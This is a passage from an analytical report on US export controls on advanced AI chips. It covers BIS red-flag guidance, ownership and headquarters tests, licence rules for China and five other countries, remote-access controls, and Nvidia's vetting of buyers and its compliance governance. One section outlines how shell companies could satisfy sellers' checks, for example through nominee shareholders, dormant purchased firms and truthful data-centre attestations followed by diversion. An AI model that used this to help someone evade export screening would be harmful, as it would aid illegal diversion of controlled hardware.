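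In May 2025 BIS made some kinds of missing information red flags, which reduces the advantage of asking few questions. Not knowing where the servers will be installed is now a red flag, even if the seller never asked. So is being unable to identify the customer's parent company. BIS has thus come close to requiring sellers of AI chips to ask questions, although under its standing guidance they still have no general duty to do so.

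### What is binding and what is advice

A seller must obey the licence requirements, the end-use controls, the bans on false statements and knowing violations, and any "is informed" letter. The checks in the May 2025 guidance are not legally required. A seller does not break the law just by skipping the site visit, and there is nothing to penalise if the chips go only where the law allows.

BIS says companies "should" carry out the seven checks, but it only encourages them to consider whether the additional customer information is worth collecting. A seller that already uses its own end-use statements need not replace them.

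Law firms have described the guidance differently. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* calls the checks recommended practices, while Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* tells companies that they must conduct heightened due diligence and follow the red-flag guidance. "Recommended" is the more accurate legal description, but a cautious company will probably follow Reed Smith's advice, because BIS can use a skipped check as evidence of what the company knew or as a reason for a larger penalty. BIS has since made part of the guidance compulsory. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with its new control on data centres.

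BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if the companies have not violated the EAR. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a secondary sanction, a penalty on foreigners for dealings that US law does not directly reach. A neocloud in Malaysia, for example, could lose its supply of US chips this way.

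### Screening an order for 1,000 servers

Suppose in June 2025 a Malaysian company founded the year before asks a Californian server maker for 1,000 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, an order worth $300 million. Exporting such servers to Malaysia does not yet require a licence, so the seller decides whether to fill the order. The customer says it will install the servers in a rented hall with a 2-megawatt power supply and rent out the computing power.

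Each server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need 10 megawatts. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, the site needs 13 megawatts, more than six times the 2 megawatts it has. It could run about 150 of the servers, but not the other 850, which are worth about $255 million.

The seller also finds problems with the customer's address, owners and delivery instructions. BIS does not say exactly what evidence clears each red flag, so the last column of the table lists what a careful seller might reasonably accept.

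| What the seller finds | Why it is a red flag | What could clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a year old | It received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 and has little business background | Managers with a record in the industry, proof of where the $300 million comes from, and signed contracts with tenants |
| Its address is a virtual office | The end user has no premises of its own there | A lease and staff at a working office, checked in person |
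| The servers are to go to a freight forwarder | The named consignee has no use for AI servers | Delivery straight to the data centre, whose operator confirms receipt |
| The hall has 2 megawatts | The site cannot run the order | A confirmed 13-megawatt supply with matching cooling, or a smaller order |
| A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns it and will not name its own shareholders | The ultimate parent may be Chinese | Ownership records that reach the people in control; a Chinese parent would mean applying for a licence |
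| It will not identify its tenants | It cannot confirm that none of them is based in China | A list of tenants and their parent companies, with a commitment to report changes |

The customer's age is the weakest of these signs, since every new business starts without a purchase history. The lack of power is much harder to explain, though there could be an innocent reason, such as a second hall under construction. In that case the seller could ship 150 servers now and the rest as the power supply grows, provided the other flags have been cleared. If the holding company still refuses to name its owners, the seller should not ship any servers, however good the data centre is.

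With a larger site, the seller would worry less about smuggling and more about who will rent the machines. A 2-megawatt hall suggests that most of the servers will end up somewhere else. A 13-megawatt hall could hold them all, but it is above the 10-megawatt threshold at which BIS wants additional scrutiny.

### What a shell company can satisfy on paper

A smuggler who reads the guidance can prepare for many of its checks. A shell company can obtain a business licence, build matching websites in two languages, rent an ordinary office and sign every certificate the seller sends. The smuggler can avoid a suspicious incorporation date by buying an older company that has stopped trading. Nominee shareholders, who hold shares on someone else's behalf, can hide a Chinese owner from a seller that looks only at the company register.

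Purchase history is harder to invent but also hard for a seller to check, because a server maker has only its own sales records. A customer that bought nothing from Dell in 2021 may have bought heavily from Supermicro, and Dell would mostly have to take the customer's word for it. BIS can compare export records across sellers, which is one reason its letters about particular buyers may be more useful than a general list of warning signs.

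The data centre's attestation is more useful than another statement from the customer because a separate company has to sign it. An honest operator will not confirm 13 megawatts that it does not have. But BIS asks the operator to confirm only that the end user may operate there and that the site is suitable. The operator does not promise that the servers will arrive or stay. A smuggler could rent suitable space in a real data centre, obtain a truthful attestation and send the servers elsewhere.

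A site visit is the hardest check to pass with documents alone. An engineer can inspect the electrical equipment, ask to see the contract with the power company and judge whether the cooling would be sufficient. This should work well against a shell company with no data centre, but it works less well against a company that has one, because an engineer who visits before the sale cannot tell where the servers will be six months later.

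The guidance therefore works best against careless or poorly funded smugglers. A well-funded smuggler can still get through, but has to spend more, involve more people and leave more records for investigators.

### Whether a published list creates liability

By publishing its red flags, BIS has made it harder for a seller to claim that it did not recognise a warning sign. Before May 2025, a sales manager might plausibly have seen no problem with a customer whose data centre had too little power. A manager at a large server maker who claims this now will be less believable. Morrison Foerster describes the guidance more favourably, as support for companies adapting to BIS's new expectations about knowledge.

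A published list still does not give a seller knowledge of any particular customer. BIS would have to show that someone at the company had the relevant facts and was aware that a violation was highly probable. The list helps BIS show that awareness more than it helps show that the person had the facts. A red flag letter helps with both, because BIS names the customer and says what the customer may have done.

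Some flags are also stronger evidence than others. If almost every neocloud is new or growing fast, shipping to one that raises only the purchase-history flags is weak evidence that the seller expected diversion. Shipping 1,000 servers to a data hall that can run only 150 is much stronger evidence, if the seller knew the figures.

The list can also help an honest seller defend itself. If the Malaysian company's servers later turn up in China, records that an engineer inspected the site and that the seller identified the owners and checked the tenants' contracts would be good evidence that the seller did not expect the diversion. The customer's signed certificate alone would help less, particularly if the seller had noticed the power shortage and never asked about it.

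## Where regulators stopped relying on sellers' judgement: ownership tests, sale conditions and licences

The May 2025 red flags leave the decision with the seller, who may mistakenly believe a customer is honest. Since then the US government has added or restated tests that depend less on the seller's impression of the customer. They concern who owns the buyer, where its parent company is based, which country the chips are going to and who will use them remotely. If a sale fails one of these tests, the seller needs a licence, however convincing the customer's explanation.

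### Ownership by listed companies

For years, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not automatically extend to its subsidiaries. BIS changed this on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, usually known as the 50 percent rule. Under the rule, exports to a foreign company need a licence if parties on the Entity List, on a separate BIS list of military end users or on certain sanctions lists together own at least half of it. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) traces the idea to a long-standing Treasury Department rule for financial sanctions.

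The rule adds together the stakes of different listed parties, even those on different lists. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership data for sanctions screening, gives the example of a company in which two listed parties hold 25% each. Exports to that company need a licence. The calculation restarts at each level of ownership. Suppose listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, and C owns half of company D. The rule covers C because A and B together own half of it. It then covers D because C owns half of D, even though A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 25%. If A held 49% of C and no other listed party had a stake, the rule would cover neither C nor D.

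The rule also created a duty to investigate, which BIS's standing guidance generally does not. Under the new red flag, number 29 on BIS's list, a seller that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign customer must determine how much. If it cannot, it has "an affirmative duty" to get a licence before going ahead. This would not necessarily help with the Malaysian company whose British Virgin Islands owner refuses to name its shareholders, because the duty begins only when the seller knows that a listed party is among them. A seller that does not know who the shareholders are has only the ordinary red flags to resolve.

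Smaller stakes and shared managers are warning signs but do not trigger the licence requirement, and control without ownership does not trigger it either. The rule also does not cover companies based in the United States, even if listed foreign companies own them, because it concerns exports.

The 50 percent rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, for all countries, as part of a trade arrangement with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. During the suspension, selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent would probably still violate the EAR, but whether a subsidiary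 is a front is a matter of judgement. BIS encourages additional checks on affiliates.

### Chinese parent companies

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because a separate test already covers most Chinese-owned buyers. That test is based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and it applies whether or not the parent is on a list.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) describes a requirement that dates from 17 November 2023, although Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) presented the guidance as closing a gap. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that companies had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. They were unsure because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would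 not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS replied that this announcement had never covered buyers with a Chinese parent.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tech Times reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The text of the guidance supports those who say there was no gap in the law, but it does not settle whether sellers had behaved as if there were one.

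Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says that a seller cannot rely on the buyer's address alone. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that BIS could enforce the licence requirement under strict liability. Suppose a server maker searches company registers, finds no Chinese parent for a Singapore customer and ships. If the customer does have a Chinese parent, hidden behind a nominee shareholder, the server maker has committed a violation, although its search should count in its favour when BIS sets the penalty.

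BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated 17 June, confirms that the guidance covers products containing the chips, so server makers have to apply it too. The guidance does not require genuine data centre operators that otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using or servicing chips they already have, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

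### Conditions for selling H200s to China

For sales to China itself, BIS kept the licence requirement but made approval possible. The rule it issued on 13 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), provides for case-by-case review of chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one of 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

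To get this review, the seller must certify several things, some of which concern the US market. The exports must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for them. Shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for American use, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. A chipmaker can check most of these conditions against its own records.

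The certifications about the customer are harder for the seller to vouch for. The application must describe the customer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own users. It must also list any remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The seller certifies that the customer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. This covers another company's future conduct, and when the seller applies, it can check little more than whether the procedures exist.

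An independent laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there, have no Chinese controlling owner and hold no financial interest in any party to the deal. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' performance matches the application. The test protects against a seller understating a chip's performance but does not make diversion less likely.

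BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The seller's judgement still matters, but the seller has to put it in writing for officials before the sale, and a false statement is itself a violation.

The more generous policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence. So a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

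### Licences for five countries and for remote access

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 did the most to take the first decision away from sellers. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil covers sales within those countries as well as shipments to them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials. The requirement does not depend on what the seller knows or suspects. If the Malaysian company had placed its order for 1,000 servers in December 2026, the server maker would have needed a licence even if the customer had ample power, a staffed office and fully disclosed owners.

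The exception for US-headquartered companies extends to their foreign subsidiaries. An American cloud company could order the same 1,000 servers for a hall next door without a licence if the seller meets the reporting requirements. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could themselves face import restrictions or tighter controls.

The control on remote access applies worldwide, but only if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country, including their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Those servers would draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS had earlier asked for extra scrutiny of a site.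 But the new threshold counts only the computing power available to the restricted customers, so a large data centre can stay under it if few of its tenants are Chinese.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting its machines between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

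Because this control depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction, it again raises the questions about red flags and deliberate ignorance. BIS expects the seller's due diligence to cover any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of its customers. But if a neocloud has no Chinese tenants when it buys the servers and signs some a year later, the new duty to seek a licence falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer. To that extent the rule supports the sellers' argument that operators are responsible for later changes of use, although a seller that knew of the plan when it shipped would not have this defence.

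Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge. BIS reaffirmed its view as recently as 2014 that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

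The November rule also resolves some of the uncertainty about foundries. It rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement but keeps the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. It also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a place subject to a licence requirement.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

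A week after the November rule took effect, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned at least two of Nvidia's customers in the state. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request. These customers are a useful test of the new rules because they have US addresses but Chinese owners. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

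One of them, Aivres, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List. It dropped the Inspur name after the United States listed the group's Chinese companies in March 2023, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The listing did not cover Aivres, which holds Nvidia's highest partner status. Kommersant, citing The New York Times, reports that Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients were Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia, which provide cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba.

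Neither ownership test would have stopped Nvidia from supplying Aivres in California, even if the 50 percent rule had not been suspended. Both tests concern exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and this is a domestic sale.

When Aivres exports a server to Malaysia, the headquarters test applies to the company receiving it. Aivres would need a licence if its customer had a Chinese parent, but its own Chinese parent does not count. Officials are therefore most likely to review such sales under the new licence requirement for Malaysia, which applies regardless of who owns the exporter. If Aivres knew that a customer would provide enough computing power to Alibaba, the remote access control would also apply.

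The other company, RiCloud AI in San Jose, is an Nvidia "preferred partner" and a unit of Yuxing InfoTech, based in Shenzhen. Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. If RiCloud opened its own data centre in Malaysia, the headquarters test would require a licence because RiCloud's ultimate parent is in China. A seller that checked only RiCloud's San Jose address could wrongly conclude that the exception for companies with US headquarters applied.

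It does less about RiCloud's customers. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a $120 million deal in which RiCloud leases Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. The lease is worth almost 200 times that profit, though there may be a good explanation, such as a new business with outside funding. A Taiwanese lessee with no Chinese parent passes the ownership test, and Taiwan is not among the five countries, so someone has to look at the accounts to question who will really use the servers.

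Companies that smuggle chips need not have Chinese owners. Deutscher also cites CBS's reporting on Topmost, a company linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. 2CRSi disclosed in October 2026 a grand jury subpoena about a client that it says it had already reported to the authorities. If that is true, the seller's judgement worked in a case where a search for Chinese owners might have found nothing.

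### Can licensing do better than sellers?

Licensing has several advantages. BIS can compare applications from different sellers and consult other agencies before it decides. The seller does not have to guess how much evidence would clear a red flag. An honest seller is also less likely to lose a sale to a careless competitor, because both need permission. A seller that described the deal truthfully and follows the licence is in a much safer position if the customer turns out to have lied.

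But officials still depend heavily on what the seller tells them. If a seller has not discovered that its customer has a Chinese parent company, it won't mention one in its licence application, and BIS will have to find it. A licence also cannot prevent a server from being moved after delivery.

The more practical objection is that BIS has too few staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about its capacity to enforce the November rule. BIS's own estimates of applications give some idea of the workload. It expected the January policy on H200-class chips to add 100 licence applications a year. Suspending the 50 percent rule for a year would spare it about 245 applications, according to Thomson Reuters.

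These numbers are not large for a national licensing agency, but the applications can be demanding to review. BIS estimates that an applicant needs 29.7 minutes to submit one. That figure does not measure how long officials need to check a company's US sales, its Chinese customer's security and a list of remote users. For the five new countries, officials may also have to trace owners through several jurisdictions. If BIS has too few staff, it can delay honest sales, approve applications without much checking, or fail to police licence conditions. Any of these would weaken the case for taking the decision away from sellers.

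Some companies may not apply for licences. According to Deutscher, the Financial Times reported on 25 November that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its GPUs to four South-East Asian countries, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A halt would leave BIS with fewer applications to review, but it would also hurt legitimate buyers.

It would not affect hardware that had already left the manufacturers. After the rule came out, CNBC found an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs for sale, including thousands of high-end B300s, many apparently meant for data centres with Chinese users. If any of these chips are already in Malaysia, selling them to another company there now requires a licence too, but BIS can enforce that requirement only if it finds out about the sale.

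## The sellers' view: they comply and cannot police the whole chain

Nvidia, the server makers and their resellers condemn diversion but say they cannot track every machine through later sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent defender of this position.

### Who is able to stop smuggling

The sellers start from the principle that governments decide who may have the chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". This makes sense because intelligence agencies know more than any sales department about which foreign companies work for the Chinese military, and a seller that refuses lawful orders because of its own suspicions may simply pass the business to a less careful rival.

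But Nvidia does try to influence the policy. In May 2025 Huang said that limiting American technology around the world was "precisely wrong", and he lobbied for permission to sell chips to China, which President Trump granted that December. The company sounded more accommodating on 30 November 2026, when it said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities.

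The sellers' second argument is that the supply chain is too long for them to police in full. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's chips go to computer manufacturers, which supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Some of those systems also pass through intermediaries, as Fortune (2025) notes, so Nvidia may be three or four sales away from a server when someone diverts it.

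Server makers say much the same about the companies that buy from them. When journalists asked about Chinese tenders that listed servers containing banned Nvidia chips, Supermicro replied that the winning suppliers were not known customers. Dell said it had found no evidence of shipping such machines to the buyers in question. It requires its distributors and resellers to obey export controls, and said that if it learned that one was not complying, it would act, ending the relationship if necessary.

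The sellers' case is strongest when a buyer avoids their official channels. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that placed a $120 million order for 300 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The company ordered from a chip broker in Malaysia instead of one of Nvidia's authorised distributors. Those distributors could have checked all their own customers perfectly and never come across the appliance company. But whoever supplied the broker with the servers could still have checked the broker.

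Huang told the Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. Customs officers can open crates and prosecutors can demand bank records, powers that Nvidia and other sellers lack. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025).

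But Nvidia has considerable power over its partners. When it halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). These were other companies' servers, and in an ordinary sale Nvidia no longer owns the chips inside them. The server makers presumably complied because they need Nvidia's next chips. It is therefore more plausible for Nvidia to say that it does not know where a server is going than to say that it cannot stop the shipment.

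### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

Nvidia's public account of smuggling changed a good deal between May 2025 and December 2026. On 17 May 2025 Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports his two reasons. The first was that a Grace Blackwell system, then Nvidia's flagship, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. The second was that Nvidia's customers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, so they "monitor themselves very carefully".

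Huang's argument about the weight of the machines was weak. Smugglers can send AI servers as ordinary freight with false papers, and a forwarder will carry two tons if paid to. Buyers in China also wanted smaller machines, like the eight-chip servers that the appliance company ordered. Huang's other reason is stronger, because a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a lot to lose, but it doesn't apply to a shell company set up for a single order.

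There were also grounds for suspicion by then. Four days earlier, BIS had published its red flags for the diversion of AI chips. Singapore was investigating possible fraud in sales of servers that its government thought might contain Nvidia chips. The Information, a technology news site, had reported the previous December that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in South-East Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought. Huang may have meant that Nvidia itself had not confirmed any case, which would be compatible with all of this, but his words went further than that.

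In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China illegally in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products is technically and financially inefficient because the company supports only authorised products, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). This reply, which did not deny that smuggling was happening, became the company's usual one. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion to China was "a losing proposition across the board" and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang repeated the point about support and repairs to shareholders in June, and added that Nvidia would put national security ahead of a commercial opportunity if the two conflicted.

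Refusing support probably makes smuggled hardware less useful, since large AI systems break down and need parts and software. Refusing is also partly a legal duty, because General Prohibition Ten forbids a company from servicing an item it knows was exported illegally. However, buyers in China have reportedly paid around $1 million for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, close to double the US list price, so they evidently expect to manage without Nvidia's help.

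In March 2026, just after US prosecutors charged three men tied to Supermicro with smuggling, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's earlier assurances about smuggling had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Huang later declined an invitation to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and instead offered its members a visit to Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

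Huang did testify in December. On December 1, House members questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours, and he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later, in public, he told the Senate committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statements, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

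Huang conceded less about Nvidia's own sales. He testified that he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed, the large Singapore buyer, was diverting chips, although Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025 over concerns from inspections.

This claim is more careful than the one he made in Taipei, because it could be true even if customers diverted chips, as long as Nvidia did not believe they were doing so. Under the EAR, not believing it would not always be enough, because awareness of a high probability also counts as knowledge. Huang was also giving his own belief about what the company believed, and the Cadence case showed that a company can be criminally liable for what its sales staff knew and hid from their colleagues. Most of Nvidia's direct customers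 are server makers, distributors and clouds. Read literally, his statement hardly covers the companies that bought from them, though he may have meant to include those too.

### Checks before a sale and the approved-buyer list

In his testimony, Huang described a global export-control team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. He did not give the team's size or the number of sales it has stopped in his written statement, so it is hard to judge how strict the team has been.

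Nvidia relies on its partners to do much of the checking when it sells through other companies. "We insist our partners are compliant," Huang said in May 2026, after Taiwan had begun operations against chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that he also said he hoped they would improve their compliance. As a powerful supplier, Nvidia could presumably do more to make them comply, and reports soon emerged that it was doing so.

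On 13 July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia. According to the report, Nvidia had stepped up due diligence in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over the previous few months, and more than half of its previous customers had failed the initial review, with neoclouds faring worst. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, and Nvidia made no public comment at the time.

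Nvidia staff reportedly visit buyers' data centres, verify their contracts and interview the end users. According to *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, a guide by the distributor Fusion Worldwide for its customers, the inspectors confirm that the site exists and has real computing capacity. They also check that the purchase contract reflects a genuine relationship with an identifiable end user, and question the people running the site to see whether their answers match the paperwork.

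These checks are stricter than BIS's guidance of May 2025, which left site visits optional. If Nvidia had applied the new checks to the Malaysian company that wanted 1,000 servers for a 2-megawatt hall, an inspector would have quickly noticed that the hall had too little power for them. Trying to interview the supposed tenants could have shown whether they existed.

The list also weakens the argument that a chipmaker cannot see beyond its direct customers. Many of the neoclouds on it must have bought from server makers or distributors, yet Nvidia was able to find them, inspect their buildings and speak to their users. The main obstacles to checking buyers before a sale therefore seem to be cost and willingness. Controlling what happens to the servers afterwards is harder, since a buyer who passes every interview can still resell them.

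Nobody outside Nvidia and the government knows how much business the list cut off. The Financial Times did not say how many companies remain on it. The removed buyers were mostly neoclouds, which vary widely in size, so losing half the customers could mean losing much more or much less than half the sales.

A company that failed the checks can reapply after making changes. Fusion Worldwide says the company must produce ownership records and proof of a real, operating data centre. The second requirement looks hard for a start-up to meet, because a start-up may have a building and a power contract but can't operate an AI data centre until someone sells it the chips.

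The Financial Times reported that the US Commerce Department provides oversight and political backing for the vetting. But the list goes beyond what the law required in July 2026, when a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent and no unresolved red flags could generally receive AI servers without a licence. Nvidia is now turning away buyers whom the published rules might have let through. Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* suggests that the company may be moving from complying with export controls to policing access to computing power. If so, "the government sets policy and we comply" no longer describes its practice very well.

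The November licence requirement has since covered Singapore and Malaysia, so many buyers there may need BIS's approval as well as Nvidia's. Japan is not among the five countries, so Nvidia's list may still be the main obstacle for Japanese buyers, apart from the test for Chinese parent companies.

### What resellers and buyers object to

Honest buyers' strongest objection is that they do not know what Nvidia requires. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* says that a Malaysian or Singaporean operator that has done nothing wrong may be off the list because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and that Nvidia has not published the criteria for getting back on. The site describes the list as a private register that Nvidia keeps at the request of a government that would rather not write one itself. A company that BIS refuses, by contrast, is dealing with a public body and published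 rules.

Delay can be expensive even for a buyer that is eventually approved. Suppose a Singapore neocloud has borrowed $30 million at 10% interest to buy 100 servers. It pays $250,000 in interest for each month it waits for Nvidia's decision, plus rent on the empty data hall. Its customers may also go to a competitor.

Nvidia has a reasonable argument for keeping some of its criteria private, since a smuggler who knows what the inspectors look for can prepare for them. But that does not explain why Nvidia could not tell a rejected buyer which part of the review it failed. A company that learns Nvidia is worried about one shareholder can supply records or buy the shareholder out, and a front for a Chinese company would struggle to do either.

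Resellers complain that Nvidia and the government expect them to trace ownership. Fusion Worldwide says most distributors and resellers "were never built" to trace a buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent. They are used to checking shipping papers. The firm expects supply to move towards established buyers with their documents in order and away from smaller or newer ones. It has an interest in saying so, because it advertises its own certifications and vetted suppliers as the answer.

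Fusion also says that before the change, a buyer registered in Singapore or Malaysia could pass Nvidia's review even if its parent was in China. If that is right, it is damaging, because Nvidia was treating a local address as sufficient when BIS had required licences for buyers with parents in China since November 2023. But Fusion does not work inside Nvidia, and it wrongly says that Reuters confirmed the Financial Times report about the list, when Reuters said it could not immediately verify it. Fusion's description is a reason to ask Nvidia what its earlier checks covered.

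The Next Web also warns that turning buyers away will help rival suppliers, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. That may prove true in time, but in mid-2026 one Chinese technology executive told the Financial Times that all domestic suppliers were sold out. If so, a rejected neocloud in Johor could not easily have bought Chinese chips instead.

### Who the compliance chief answers to

Nvidia reorganised its compliance work in November 2026.

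While Huang was away, NVIDIA's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the three-director committee, which must meet at least quarterly and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. NVIDIA said on 17 November that its existing national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to interim chief executive Colette Kress on day-to-day operations.

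A week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced three senior positions. A new chief compliance officer will oversee compliance across the company, including export controls, and report to both the chief executive and the board. Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for the job. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang, and so will a new vice president for global intelligence, who leads a team with government experience.

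One of the sellers' main difficulties is that officials often know more about a suspicious buyer than the seller does. The intelligence team should help with this, but it may also increase Nvidia's legal exposure, because the company will have to resolve any red flags the team finds.

The dispute is about Nvidia's compliance chief reporting to its chief executive, Huang. Nvidia had earlier planned for the position to report through a committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), and it did not explain to Reuters why all three officers would now report to Huang. Some of the concern is specific to Huang, given his tie to a former executive of one of Nvidia's most heavily scrutinised customers. But the arrangement would raise questions under any chief executive, because someone whose job is to increase sales would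 have authority over the person who has to block some of them.

Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He said the important question is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia did not specify this in its announcement. If the board has this power, the compliance chief could refuse a multi-billion-dollar order over Huang's objections and expect to keep the job. If Huang has it, the officer can still complain to the directors, but at much greater personal risk.

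## The critics' view: sellers gain from not looking

Critics see the dispute over who Nvidia's compliance chief answers to as part of a larger problem. A seller that asks few questions loses fewer sales and collects less evidence that prosecutors could use against it. Other critics think even a scrupulous company would fail to catch smugglers, because that is a government's job.

### Two letters from the Senate

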